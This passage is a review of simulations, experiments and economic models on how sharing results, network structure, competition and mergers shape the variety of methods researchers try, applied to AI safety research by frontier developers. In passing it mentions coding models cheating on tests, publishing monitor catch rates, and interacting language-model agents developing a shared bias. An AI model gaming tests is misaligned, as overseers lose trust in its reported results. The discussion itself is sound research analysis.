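Each researcher in Zollman's 2007 model holds a single estimate, the probability that B is better, whereas real scientists hold theories that predict many things. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulated agents that hold several rival theories at the same time. For each theory, an agent has a set of predictions and a separate weight for how much it favours that theory. It can share the predictions, the weights or both with its neighbours.

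One example is an eighteenth-century dispute about burning. According to the phlogiston theory, a burning object releases a substance and should lose mass. According to the oxygen theory, it takes something in and can gain mass. In one simulation, 24 agents saw objects lose mass for 80 rounds, and then the evidence reversed. Four agents saw the new evidence clearly, while the other 20 saw only a faint version. When the agents shared their weights, the 20 became almost certain of the oxygen theory. When the agents shared only predictions, the 20 did not become that certain in the remaining 520 rounds, and they moved toward the theory more slowly than agents who shared nothing. Sharing both was fastest and gave the 20 more accurate predictions than sharing weights alone.

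In a second simulation, eight agents observed only changes in mass and eight observed only the gas that burning objects took up. The two groups exchanged predictions and still ended up favouring different theories. Both groups chose the oxygen theory once they also shared their weights.

This suggests that developers should share more than scores. A company could publish how often its monitor catches bad behaviour and also say whether it would still rely on monitoring as models improve, since other companies may lack the evidence to judge that for themselves. But a mistaken judgement could also spread this way, so the company should explain its reasons.

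Hallgren and colleagues also found that agents changed their minds faster in a complete network than in a cycle. This does not count against the Zollman effect, because the agents received new observations every round whatever they believed, so giving up on a theory could not cut off the evidence for it. The simulations also cannot show whether it is worth keeping an unpopular theory under consideration, because the agents didn't choose experiments or invent theories, and both theories stayed available throughout. Hallgren and colleagues raise the concern that if a language model working as a scientist fits everything it reads into one account, it might keep refining that account and fail to notice that a rival explains the data better.

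### Does AI safety fit the conditions?

Safety research has some features that make it useful to share less. There are few frontier developers, and their best experiments are expensive. But the case for withholding results is weak, because developers can protect unpopular methods with fewer drawbacks by continuing to fund them.

Whether the group counts as small depends on who chooses the methods. If each company's leaders pick one method for the whole company, five developers are like five researchers in the model. A complete network of five fails up to 23% of the time, against 11% for ten. But each company employs many safety researchers, and others work at universities and non-profits. If these researchers choose for themselves, the group has hundreds of members and the effect nearly vanishes. AI agents that do research may count as fewer members than there are agents, since copies of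 one model are likely to start with similar beliefs.

Developers can collect far more data on some methods than on others. An average batch of n trials multiplies the odds by roughly exp(8ne²), where e is the difference between the options' success rates. Suppose two monitors differ by five percentage points and a developer can run them on 1,000 recorded cases. One average batch then multiplies the odds by several hundred million, so there is no reason to withhold the results. Now suppose a training method works 60% of the time instead of 50%, and each test takes a full training run. One average trial multiplies the odds by only 1.08, which puts the problem between the first two rows of the table above. An unlucky result could then lead everyone to abandon a method that is better by a worthwhile margin. Withholding results is also most wasteful in such cases, because each one costs the most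 to produce.

Identifying the better method can be hard even when each test takes few resources, if the methods are nearly equal. But then the wrong choice does little harm. If A works 50% of the time and B works 50.1% of the time, a group that settles on A loses one success per thousand attempts on average.

Companies may also be slower to switch methods than the researchers in Zollman's simulations. A developer that has hired interpretability specialists and built tools for them is unlikely to disband the team after one disappointing paper. Similarly slow switching removed the cycle's advantage in Frey and Šešelja's simulations. Slow switching would be less typical of a small company that can afford only one line of safety research.

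The bigger difficulty is that luck is the only source of error in Bala and Goyal's model, and enough trials always correct it. More trials on current AI systems can't reveal a flaw that shows only in more capable ones. Sharing less wouldn't help, because each developer would reach the same wrong conclusion alone, so they would need different kinds of tests. Bala and Goyal's model also rules out the mistake that worries people most about early convergence, that everyone adopts a new method with a hidden flaw. In their model, anyone who uses a bad new method soon finds out that it is bad.

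Success rates in the model never change either. *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil, 2024) studies what happens when the best option changes over time. Groups in close communication all move quickly to the current best option, so nobody is trying the alternatives when one of them becomes better. If the environment changes fast enough, a network with only strong links does little better in the long run than choosing at random. Networks that combine strong and weak links can do better. This may be a better reason than the Zollman effect to worry about close coordination on AI safety, because each generation of models could change which method works best. Researchers may also have to maintain a diversity of methods for longer than "transient" suggests.

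Researchers in these models choose from a fixed menu of methods, but much of safety research involves inventing and improving methods. A developer that reads about a rival's failed technique might see how to repair it or combine it with one of its own. Bandit problems leave out this benefit of sharing. Sharing could also narrow the search if everyone starts improving the same technique and nobody looks for a different one. Models of rugged landscapes, in which researchers improve a solution step by step, can represent both possibilities.

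## Does sharing less help on hard problems with many possible solutions?

Sharing less can help on hard problems if people drop their own solution whenever they see a better one. It helps much less, and can do harm, if they use what they see to improve their own work. Simulations and experiments with people have given opposite answers, partly because they involve different kinds of copying.

### Rugged landscapes

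In a bandit problem, researchers choose between a few separate options. A safety method is more like a design with many parts. For example, a developer that wants to monitor a model's written reasoning must decide how to train the model to write it, what the monitor should look for, and what happens when the monitor raises an alarm. A decision that works well for one part may stop working when another part changes.

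The NK model represents problems of this kind. Theoretical biologists developed it in the 1980s to study how variants of a gene work together. A design consists of N yes-or-no choices, written as a string of ones and zeros. Each choice contributes between 0 and 1 to the design's score, and its contribution depends on that choice and on K of the others. The score is the average contribution:

f(d) = (1/N) × Σ φᵢ(dᵢ, and the K choices that affect dᵢ)

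The modeller draws the contributions φᵢ at random. If K is 0, a team can settle each choice separately, so it reaches the best design from any starting point by making one improvement at a time. If K is N − 1, changing any choice redraws every contribution, so similar designs have unrelated scores. A design is a local peak if no single change improves it. At K = N − 1, a design and its N neighbours are all equally likely to score highest among the group, so each design is a peak with probability 1/(N + 1). With 20 choices there are 1,048,576 designs and about 50,000 peaks, only one of which is the best design. Most studies use values of K in between, where good designs tend to lie near other good ones but there are still many local peaks that fall short of the best design.

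### How copying the leader traps a group

Suppose a method has three choices, and its eight possible designs have these scores:

| Design | Score | Where the best single changes lead |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 90 | Already at the higher peak |
| 000 | 60 | Already at the lower peak |
| 001 | 50 | 000 |
| 011 | 40 | 111 |
| 101 | 40 | 111 |
| 110 | 30 | 111 |
| 010 | 20 | 000 |
| 100 | 20 | 000 |

One team starts at 001 and another at 110. If the second team copies the first straight away, both score 50 and the average rises from 40 to 50. Both then move to 000, which scores 60, and get stuck because changing any one digit from there lowers the score. If each team had improved its own design before looking at the other's, the second would have reached 111, which scores 90, in one step, and the first could then have copied it.

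Suppose five teams start at random designs. If they all copy the leader before improving anything, they have about a 42% chance of ending up on the lower peak. If they improve their own designs first and copy afterwards, they miss the higher peak only if all five started below the lower one, a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%. Doubling the number of teams to ten reduces the 42% only to 25%, so in this example the timing of copying matters more than the number of teams.

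Grim, Singer and colleagues, in *Scientific Networks on Data Landscapes*, measure a problem's difficulty by its "fiendishness index", which is 42% here. The index is the chance that the best of several random starting points does not lead uphill to the best solution. A problem can have a high index because the best solution looks unpromising until someone has nearly found it.

### Fast and slow networks

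In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated this kind of trap with a network of 100 agents on an NK landscape with 20 choices. Each agent copied its best-scoring neighbour if that neighbour's score was higher than its own. Otherwise it tried changing one choice at random and kept the change if it helped. When all the agents could see each other, scores rose quickly and then levelled off. When the agents were arranged in a line and could see only their immediate neighbours, scores rose slowly but ended higher, because a good early design took so long to spread that agents elsewhere had time to develop their own.

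A group with a deadline next month should share widely, while a group with years to work might do better with slower communication. AI developers don't know which situation they are in.

It may not be necessary to slow the spread of solutions. In *Better than Best* (Wu, 2023), some groups of agents copied a randomly chosen neighbour who was doing better than they were, instead of the best one. These groups started more slowly than groups that copied the best, but usually ended with higher scores. They did so in every setting where agents copied less often than every round, and in more than 74% of settings overall. As Wu added connections, groups that copied the best did markedly worse, while groups that copied a random better neighbour kept nearly all of their accuracy.

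The rule is less reliable when agents copy every round, because a promising design may need several rounds of work before it scores well. If a group is split between two designs, everyone copies whichever improves first, even if the other would eventually have scored higher.

Wu also mixed the two kinds of agent. They all ended up at the same design, but agents who copied the best scored higher along the way because they benefited from others' exploration. This is the public goods problem that Zollman's review describes, and one of Wu's remedies is likewise for funders to pay for exploratory work.

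How connected a group is does not by itself determine whether it finds the best solution. Grim and colleagues simulated scientists who moved halfway towards the best answer they could see, with some random error, on landscapes where the best answer overall was a narrow spike slightly higher than a broad hump. The time they took to agree roughly followed the average number of steps between members of the network, but neither that average nor how tightly the members clustered predicted whether anyone found the spike.

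### Experiments with people

*Propagation of Innovations in Networked Groups* (Winter Mason, Andy Jones and Robert Goldstone, 2008) reports an early test with people. Participants guessed numbers between 0 and 100 for 15 rounds. A hidden curve, with some noise added, set the score for each guess, and participants also saw their neighbours' guesses and scores. Fully connected groups did best when the curve had a single broad peak. When it had several peaks, groups did better in a "small-world" network, made of local clusters with a few long-distance links. When the only peak was very narrow, a lattice, in which people saw only those near them, worked best. These results fit the simulations well.

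Four years later, a larger study found the opposite, that groups did better when news spread faster. *Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) reports 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 searched for oil on a map with many peaks, which should have favoured slow networks. Everyone had three neighbours, so the networks differed only in how many steps news needed to cross the group.

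More recently, Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, found instead that slower sharing helped. They recruited data scientists to compete on difficult statistical modelling problems, which are closer to real research than guessing numbers. They ran 16 competitions in eight pairs. Both teams in a pair had the same problem, but information spread more slowly through one team's network. The team with the slower network found better solutions in every pair. If the network made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 256.

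In Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd's *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016), players mixed ingredients to develop a medicine. They could improve it along either of two paths, but the most complex medicines needed products from both. In fully connected groups, players copied whoever was ahead, and the whole group followed one path. Partly connected groups kept more variety and developed complex medicines that no fully connected group produced.

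Groups can also vary contact over time. In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and David Lazer (2018) gave groups of three the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Some people saw their partners' routes in every round, some in only a few rounds, and some never. Those who never saw them found the best route more often than those who always did, but had a worse average. Groups with intermittent contact had a good average and also often found the best route. They improved most when they saw each other's routes after a period of working alone.

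That is the same advantage as climbing first and copying later. It also shows that "less sharing" can mean sharing everything at longer intervals, which avoids much of the waste of keeping results secret.

### Why the experiments disagree

One explanation is that people do more with a neighbour's solution than copy it. In *Copy or collaborate?*, Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025) simulated 16 agents on the same kind of landscape as Mason and Watts. Each agent had one of 100 skills, which let it see some solutions that others would miss. It could copy its best neighbour, or collaborate by asking its neighbours to use their skills to find improvements to its current solution. When agents only copied, a line did better than a fully connected network, as Lazer and Friedman had found. When they only collaborated, the fully connected network did better.

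When agents only copied each other, the group's best solution was worse than when agents never communicated, but the average was better because everyone ended up with a fairly good solution. Agents who only collaborated had the opposite problem, since one might find an excellent solution that nobody else adopted. In another set of runs, Akçakır and colleagues gave groups ten rounds and had them collaborate first and copy later. With even one round of collaboration, the fully connected network did better than the line on both the best and the average solution.

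This is probably only part of the explanation for Mason and Watts's result. The players saw only their neighbours' drilling locations and earnings, so they couldn't ask for advice. They may have treated a neighbour's success as a hint about where to look, which would be a weak form of collaboration. But the explanation fits Brackbill and Centola's competitions, in which participants improved their own models step by step and adopted another model only if it was better. These rules are close to those in the copying simulations, and the slower networks won.

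The copying rule also matters when people only copy. In simulations from 2016, Daniel Barkoczi and Mirta Galesic compared agents who copied the best performer they could see with agents who copied the most common solution. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reports that groups did best when either the rule or the network spread solutions quickly and the other preserved variety. A fast network worked well when agents copied the most common solution, which preserves variety for longer, and badly when they copied the best performer.

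Studies of real teams also disagree. *Patterns of ties in problem-solving networks and their dynamic properties* reports that a meta-analysis of 37 studies found a modest tendency for more densely connected teams to perform better. Other studies found that a moderate density worked best, and some found no relationship. These teams had 3 to 15 members and did many kinds of work, so many of their problems were probably not rugged.

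For AI developers, the distinction between copying and collaborating is more useful than the average result. The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025 were close to what Akçakır and colleagues call collaboration, and the simulations suggest that more of it would help. A company that replaces its training method because a rival reports a higher score is copying, and wide, early sharing does the most damage when companies copy.

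### Sharing unfinished work

Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani ran a more realistic test of when to share, using a contest in computational biology (*"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, 2015). They divided 733 participants into matched groups, which competed for prizes on the same problem. In some groups, participants could see and reuse each other's solutions during the contest. In others, solutions stayed secret until the end.

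Fewer people took part when they had to disclose unfinished work, and those who took part put in less effort. Their average performance was still higher, because they focused on improving the approaches that were already working best. The groups that worked in secret tried a wider range of approaches, and their results varied more.

Early disclosure therefore got better results from less work. But the contest could score each entry quickly and accurately, so participants who converged on a leading approach knew it was good. Developers who share early results on a safety method can't be nearly as sure. The drop in effort also has a different cause from the drop in variety. People have less reason to work hard on something a competitor can take before the prizes are awarded. If a company shares for other reasons, such as reducing a danger it also faces, its effort might fall by less.

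### Do tightly linked communities produce less reliable findings?

People in these simulations and experiments look for good solutions, but researchers also need to confirm each other's findings. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Valentin Danchev, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans (2019) compared 51,292 published claims about how drugs and other chemicals affect genes with the results of a large automated testing programme. Claims from a single paper agreed with those results 19% more often than expected by chance. Claims from several papers agreed 45.5% more often than expected by chance, although the margin of error ran from about 22% to 74%.

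They then looked at 2,493 claims with at least two published findings. Claims held up less often when the papers behind them shared authors and used similar methods than when independent teams had reached them in different ways. This is a correlation, so something else about those communities could explain it. An automated test can also miss effects that appear only in certain cells or conditions. Still, this evidence comes from real science rather than a model of copying, and it agrees with the case for diversity.

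*The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (Duede and Evans, 2024) explains why this may happen. Scientists who share data, methods and collaborators understand and trust each other's work more, and their results agree more often. But part of that agreement comes from what they share, so it is weaker evidence than it seems. A stricter test, which Duede and Evans call conceptual replication, is whether a different team reaches the same result with different methods and data. The paradox is that scientists also need common methods and training to judge whether another team's work deserves trust.

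They think a new technology needs less of this, since only the manufacturer has to be able to make it work again. A scientific claim is supposed to hold beyond the laboratory that produced it. Safety methods look like technology, but the important claim about them, that they will work on more capable models, is a scientific one. If a second developer confirms a method using the first developer's tests and code, and perhaps some of its former staff, it has checked for mistakes in the original work but learned little about whether the method will generalise.

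Duede and Evans also offer an example of early convergence from the history of AI. For decades, most researchers built systems that followed explicit logical rules. Early successes in areas such as chess and theorem proving drew interest and funding away from neural networks. The rule-based systems then failed to extend to messier problems, and neural networks, the basis of today's models, took over once computers were powerful enough. The field committed to one method too early, but less communication between researchers might not have helped much. They all had the same slow computers, and they had good reason to think neural networks worked worse on those machines. It did help that a few people kept working on the unpopular approach until conditions changed.

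### When nobody can see the true score

Agents in an NK simulation can get stuck on a lower peak, but they know exactly how good each design is. Developers could make a different mistake by sharing a method that only appears to work. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) simulated this problem. Its simulated scientists ran experiments on an artificial world and built theories in the form of small neural networks. They judged a theory by how well it fitted the data they had collected, while Louis and Dubova could also measure how well it described the whole world.

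Across 2,301 simulations, the scientists overestimated their theories, and the overestimate grew as the world became more complex. This happened even when they learned nothing from each other, so working separately does not eliminate the problem. But the overestimate was larger when scientists strongly preferred to copy theories that seemed successful.

That preference made little difference on average, but it improved the worst theories and made the best ones worse. Among the worst quarter, the typical error was 114 in communities with a strong preference for success and 168 in those with none. Among the best quarter, the typical error was 88 even in communities that were good at telling which theories were accurate, compared with 68 where scientists had no preference for success. Copying had removed the worst theories, but also much of the variety that could have led to better ones.

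This is a bad trade while developers are still searching for a method, because one excellent result can serve them all, but it could be a good one once they deploy powerful systems. The simulation supports widely sharing methods that prevent known failures in products. It also supports being slower to drop unusual research projects when a rival's method has better test scores.

Louis and Dubova also let an optimiser choose how the scientists learned, to make their theories look as successful as possible. In all six kinds of world, it chose a strong preference for success and the most complex theories available. Those settings made the theories' actual performance worse. Developers who compete for the highest score on the same safety test could likewise end up with methods that look better but work worse, without anyone intending it.

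### Researchers who rely on the same AI tools

Scientists can also converge without reading each other's work, if they all ask the same AI system for advice. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) added such a system to an NK landscape. Each of 100 research teams had a design with 20 choices, and the AI could advise on ten of them. When a team asked, the AI recommended the best-performing team's settings for those ten choices. Teams adopted the advice only if it improved their own design.

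This uniform advice reduced the variety of designs by about 25% on average. Its effect on quality depended on how separable the problem was, measured by the share of each choice's dependencies that lay within its own half of the design. When the share was 80% or more, teams that used the AI in moderation produced better designs than teams without it. When it was 70% or less, the AI helped little at best, and heavy use made the designs worse because settings that suited the leading team didn't suit the others.

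The AI was more likely to hurt skilled communities. When each team could explore only five of the 20 choices by itself, the AI filled gaps and produced a small, lasting improvement. When teams could explore 15, the AI still sped up early progress, but they often ended with worse designs than they would have found without it. Frontier developers employ many of the field's most capable researchers, so they are probably more like the second group.

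Fazelpour and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to recommend settings from a random team in the top tenth instead of always from the leader. That helped only on separable problems, because on the others it just varied which unsuitable advice a team received. The second remedy, personal advice, worked better. The AI looked at a team's whole design and recommended the single change that would improve it most. This helped on every kind of problem and, when used lightly, preserved variety. It worked even better if the teams spent their own time on the choices the AI couldn't handle.

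The personal adviser had perfect information about the effect of each change, which no real system has. The simulation also let teams reject bad advice immediately. In safety research, a team may follow plausible advice for months before it discovers the problem, or never discover it, so the harm from uniform advice could be larger than in the simulation.

Some of this convergence may carry over to research by AI agents. The review by Hemmatian and colleagues covers experiments in which groups of language models solve problems together. It finds that moderately sparse connections work best, much as they do for people, because they let useful ideas through and slow the spread of errors. But unlike human groups, AI groups can lose most of their variety when copies of a few near-identical agents spread through the network. In one experiment the review describes, agents that showed no bias individually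 developed a strong shared bias once they interacted, so testing each agent separately would not have revealed the problem.

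## Do competing firms try more approaches than cooperating ones?

Competing firms often try more approaches than they would if they merged, but fewer than would be best for society, because too many of them pursue the most promising ones. This conclusion comes mostly from economists' studies of products that firms can sell. A safety method mainly benefits people other than the developer that finds it, so developers who share the costs of research may try more approaches than rivals would.

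### One firm or several

In the simplest version of the model in *Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity* (Farrell, Gilbert and Katz, 2002), one organisation can do everything that several firms could do, and coordinate as well. Each research project either succeeds and lowers a firm's production costs or fails and changes nothing, and a second success saves nothing more. A monopolist with a fixed research budget would spread it across projects to get the best chance of at least one success, which is also the best use of that budget for society. So, leaving aside how a large organisation makes decisions, the number of firms matters only if it changes how much they spend or what they gain by beating each other.

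In 1987, Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz proved that the number of firms sometimes makes no difference. They assumed that firms sell identical products and undercut each other's prices, which economists call Bertrand competition. Two firms with the same new technology would compete away the profit from it, so a firm earns a prize π only if it alone succeeds. Suppose each project costs m and succeeds independently with probability ρ. The industry's Kth project pays off only if it succeeds and the other K − 1 fail, so its expected return is

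ρ(1 − ρ)^(K − 1) π.

Firms add projects until this return falls below m. The return depends on the total number of projects, regardless of which firms run them. For example, suppose the prize is 100 and each project costs 5 and has a 10% chance of success. The seventh project returns 5.3 on average and the eighth returns 4.8, so the industry runs seven projects whether it has two firms or seven.

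Farrell and colleagues show that this result does not hold when competition is softer. Suppose the firms form a cartel that fixes prices and splits sales evenly, but still do research separately. A firm now gains from its own success even if others have also succeeded, because its costs fall and the price doesn't. As the number of firms grows, each sells less and so has less reason to do research, but the industry's total number of projects can rise or fall. Even when the total rises, society is no better off in their example, because each firm uses only its own discoveries and a success lowers costs for a smaller share of production. Licensing could solve this if inventors could charge the full value of their discoveries.

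In another common model, Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce and the market sets the price. In Farrell and colleagues' example, the number of projects peaks at four firms and total welfare peaks at six. Those figures depend on the numbers they chose, so we can't use them to infer how many AI developers would be best.

Competition can also produce too much variety. If patents cover two research paths separately, a firm that expects to succeed on one has a reason to pursue the other just to stop a rival from patenting it, even though society gains nothing from a second success.

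### Two firms and two paths

Suppose two firms can afford one project each. Path A has a 60% chance of working and path B has a 40% chance, independently of A. Firms on the same path succeed or fail together. A firm that succeeds alone earns 100, and if both succeed they earn 50 each.

If both firms choose A, each earns 30 on average. A firm that switches to B succeeds 40% of the time, and then earns 100 if A has failed or 50 if A has worked. Those earnings average 70, so the firm can expect only 28 from switching. Both firms therefore stay on A, and the chance that anyone succeeds is 60%. A joint planner would put one firm on each path, which raises the chance to 76%.

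The firms would split up by themselves if B were promising enough. How promising it has to be depends on what they earn when both succeed:

| Each firm's earnings if both succeed | Firms take different paths if B's chance is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 20 | 23% |
| 50 | 43% |
| 80 | 55% |

Fierce competition pushes the firms to try different approaches, because success is worth almost nothing to either firm if both achieve it. They both choose the safer approach when each can still do well from a shared success.

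A planner should sometimes keep both firms on A, because a second team might succeed where the first failed, for example if it has better engineers. The planner should move the second team to B only if B is more likely to work than that team is to succeed at A after the first team fails. For instance, if the two attempts at A were fully independent, both firms should stay on A, which would give an 84% chance of success.

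The example also depends on each firm having only one project. Suppose the firms could run more at a cost of 10 each. A firm already working on A would gain 16 on average by adding B, because 16% of the time B works and A fails. That gain exceeds the cost, so one of the firms would fund both paths. Farrell and colleagues criticise models with one project per firm because they make industries with few firms look less varied than they would be. Frontier developers can run many small projects at once, but they may have the resources for only one or two experiments that need their largest models.

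### Why rivals choose similar projects

Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, found the same bias towards similar projects in a more general model. Society benefits no matter which firm solves the problem, but each firm wants to be the one that solves it. A firm that moves away from its rival's approach makes the rival more likely to succeed if the firm itself fails. Society gains from this insurance but the firm doesn't, so the firm moves away less than a planner would want. In the model, unusual approaches also cost more, which pulls the firms closer together.

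Dasgupta and Maskin first assume that the winner collects the whole benefit to society. The bias remains when they drop this assumption for projects that either succeed or fail. Their equations imply that the bias shrinks as the reward for succeeding alone grows relative to the reward for succeeding alongside a rival, which matches the table above. They also find that rivals spend too much on research, and often take too many risks, because a firm loses more than society does when it loses the race.

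Rivals can also choose the same project when a product needs several inventions. In *Selection Biases in Complementary R&D Projects*, Choi and Gerlach (2011) describe two firms with two periods to develop two components, A and B. A firm that works on A is certain to succeed, while a firm that works on B has a 50% chance in each period. If the firms start on different components, they have an 87.5% chance of developing both. If they both start with A, the chance falls to 75%. They still both start with A, because whoever patents it can demand half the profits from anyone who later develops B. When its rival starts with A, a firm expects 12/32 of the final product's value if it also starts with A, and 11/32 if it starts with B.

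Safety methods often work in combination too. Developers rarely need a patent to use a method, so the exact motive in this model probably matters less to them. But they could still neglect the harder component if the easier one brings more recognition.

### Credit for being first

Scientists who compete for recognition face a similar choice. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that wanting credit can spread scientists across methods better than simply wanting the truth. Suppose nine scientists must choose between method A, which has a 60% chance of being right, and method B, which has a 30% chance, and at most one of them is right. If the scientists all choose A because it is more likely to be right, nobody works on B. But if those who choose the right method share the credit equally, six will choose A and three will choose B, because each then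 expects a tenth of the credit.

In practice, most of the credit goes to whoever publishes first. Michael Strevens argued in 2003 that this custom serves society's interests, since a second discovery of the same thing adds little. Dasgupta and Maskin start from the same custom but conclude that academics "work on projects which are far too similar". Both views can be right, because Kitcher compares scientists who want credit with scientists who don't, while Dasgupta and Maskin compare them with an ideal planner. Competing for credit may produce more variety than having no such incentive, but less than an ideal planner would choose.

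### Mergers and stronger competition

In 1998 the US Department of Justice blocked a merger between the defence companies Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, which would have cut the number of major suppliers of military aircraft and electronics from three to two. The main worry was that the companies would try fewer approaches, rather than that research spending would fall, because the Defense Department paid for most of the research.

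*The road not taken* (Letina, 2016) models this worry. Firms choose from many possible projects, each equally likely to be the only one that works, and can run as many as they like. The projects differ in cost, so several firms pursue the cheap ones, fewer pursue the expensive ones, and nobody pursues the most expensive. A merger reduces duplication, but it also either reduces variety or leaves it unchanged. More intense competition between the same number of firms also reduces duplication, but it increases variety, because firms look for projects their rivals aren't pursuing.

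In the two-path example, a merger can reduce the number of paths tried. If B's chance of working rises to 50% and each project costs 25, the competing firms now take different paths and expect profits of 20 and 10. A merged firm would expect a profit of 35 from running A alone and 30 from running both, so it would drop B. The chance that someone succeeds would then fall from 80% to 60%.

Dropping B would be the right choice if 100 were the full value of a success. But customers usually gain too, so the merged firm drops projects too readily. Letina finds that, in a large class of models, even competing firms invest too little in variety, and recommends subsidising costly projects with potentially high payoffs. A merger that makes research more efficient may not reduce variety. *Mergers and innovation portfolios* (Moraga‐González, Motchenkova and Nevrekar, 2022) finds that a merger can help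 or hurt, depending on how much of each project's value to society the firms capture.

### Methods that pay off later

Competing firms can also neglect a technology because few people want to buy it yet. Acemoglu (2011), in *Diversity and Technological Progress*, gives the example of cars. Until the 2000s, nearly all vehicle research went into petrol engines, although many people expected a large market for alternatives one day. A company could sell a better petrol engine immediately, but if it improved electric cars, somebody else would probably have overtaken its design by the time people wanted to buy one.

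In Acemoglu's simplest model, a scientist divides their time between the current technology and an alternative that may replace it. Suppose the chance of replacement is 50%, each improvement raises quality by 20%, and the chance of making one grows with the square root of the time spent. If there is also a 50% chance that others will soon improve on the scientist's work, the scientist spends about 4% of their time on the alternative, while a planner would want 11%. If the chance that others will improve on it rises to 90%, the scientist's share falls to 0.2%, but the planner's rises to 12%. Faster progress makes early work on the alternative less profitable for the scientist and slightly more valuable to society, because others will build on it.

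This problem probably affects AI safety more than most fields. A method that stops current coding models from cheating on tests improves a product companies already sell. But methods that would matter only for much more capable models earn nothing yet, and newer research may make them obsolete before anyone needs them.

Acemoglu's partial remedy is a more varied group of researchers. Some people will work on an unprofitable alternative because they find it interesting, are unusually good at it, or expect the switch to it to come sooner than others do. That is a reason to have safety researchers who don't all depend on the same few employers.

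### What mergers did to drug research

Economists have studied mergers most closely in the drug industry, where public records let them follow a project after its owner changes. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) tracked more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies. They counted an acquired project as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same kind of condition in the same way. After the purchase, buyers were 23.4% less likely to continue developing overlapping projects than other acquired ones. Development rates in the two groups had been similar before the purchase.

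The drop was concentrated where the buyer had most to lose, in markets with few competing drugs or where its own patent had many years left. Purchases of overlapping companies also clustered just below the price at which the parties had to notify the US competition authorities. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions were "killer acquisitions", made to end a potential competitor's project. They looked for signs that buyers had put the acquired technology or staff to better use, and found none. But they think the overall effect on society is unclear, because the hope of selling to a large company also encourages people to start new projects.

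These killed projects were close substitutes for something the buyer already had, so the industry clearly lost duplicate projects, but less clearly lost variety. *Seeking efficiency or price gouging?* (Hammoudeh and Nain, 2024) offers more direct evidence on variety, finding that less innovative buyers cut research after a merger and moved from highly novel drugs to cheaper, less risky ones. *Mergers, Product Prices, and Innovation* (Bonaimé and Wang, 2022) found that mergers led to more innovation in labelling and manufacturing, but not to more approvals of new drugs. *Mergers Alter R&D Activity*, in Pharmaceutical Executive, reports an older analysis of 22 companies that merged between 1988 and 1999. Three years after a merger, they had 34% fewer projects in development on average. That figure is weaker evidence, because companies often merge when their research is already going badly.

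Other studies are more favourable to mergers. Al-Chanati, Cattivelli and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical study of the impact of mergers and acquisitions*, found that acquired drug projects were more likely to reach patients than projects that weren't acquired. The same was true of novel drugs, which they defined as those the US regulator had put on a faster review track. Small companies' projects did better when bought by a large company than by another small one. Large companies can pay for late trials, which cost about ten times as much as early ones, and they know how to get a drug approved. But they can also pick the most promising projects to buy, which would produce the same pattern even if they did nothing to improve a project's chances. Al-Chanati and colleagues work for an economic consultancy and describe their main result as an association.

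*Are M&As Spurring or Stifling Innovation?* (Malek, Seldeslachts and Veugelers, 2025) helps to explain the disagreement. The study followed 1,345 diabetes projects between 1997 and 2017, of which 144 changed owners. On average, companies abandoned the acquired projects more often than similar ones and filed fewer new patents on them. The results were worst when the buyer had no diabetes research of its own. But if the buyer already sold a diabetes drug and had projects similar to the acquired ones in both technology and purpose, the acquired projects were less likely to end than if nobody had bought them. These deals also led to more patents than others did, which suggests that the two teams learned from each other. The buyers in these deals were not the market leaders.

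Merging similar projects can end one of them or help both, and which happens seems to depend partly on whether the buyer has a dominant product to protect. Duede and Evans, who worry about closely linked scientific communities, propose something like merger review for science. An expert body would advise funders when one group or approach was becoming too dominant in a field.

### Should the first discoverer get exclusive rights?

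Besides merging, another way to stop rivals from repeating each other's work is to give whoever makes a discovery the sole right to explore around it. This should encourage people to look for new ideas, but it also keeps others from building on them. *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants* (Lampert, Meir and Teodorescu, 2025) tests this trade-off with a mathematical model and a laboratory game.

Groups of four players searched a map for treasure, which came in clusters of three. The first treasure in a cluster was worth 320 points and the other two were worth 80 each. Searching one spot cost between 5 and 35 points. Players saw each other's successes but not their failures. In some groups, a player who found the first treasure got exclusive access to the spots around it, while in others anybody could search there.

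For this game, the model predicts that protection makes players about 20% more willing to look for new clusters. In the experiment, players without protection searched for them in 53% of the rounds and players with protection in 60%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lampert and colleagues think that people respond more to how often they win than to how much, and protection makes a first discovery more valuable without making it more likely.

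Protection had clearer effects after a discovery. It reduced the rate of follow-up searching from 90% to 78%, but made searching more efficient. The main benefit of exclusive rights was that they divided up the territory, so players no longer dug in the same places and needed about 7 searches per treasure, compared with 8.4 without protection.

Developers could get much of that benefit without exclusive rights. Lampert and colleagues suggest that competitors share or trade information about failed searches, which would let everyone avoid known dead ends while still building on each other's successes. But the game had no fake treasures, so it can't show how well this works when a promising safety result turns out to be wrong.

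### Do these results apply to safety research?

In most of these models, a firm tries a different approach because it hopes to keep much of the reward. That motive is weaker in safety research. If a developer finds a way to prevent an AI catastrophe, nearly everyone benefits, including people who never buy its products. Its rivals may also be able to copy the method as soon as it is published, and the developer has good reason to want them to.

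The Sah and Stiglitz formula illustrates how much this could matter. In the earlier example, firms ran seven projects to win a prize of 100, with a 52% chance that at least one would succeed. If a success were worth 1,000 to society, it would be worth running 29 projects, which would raise that chance to 95%.

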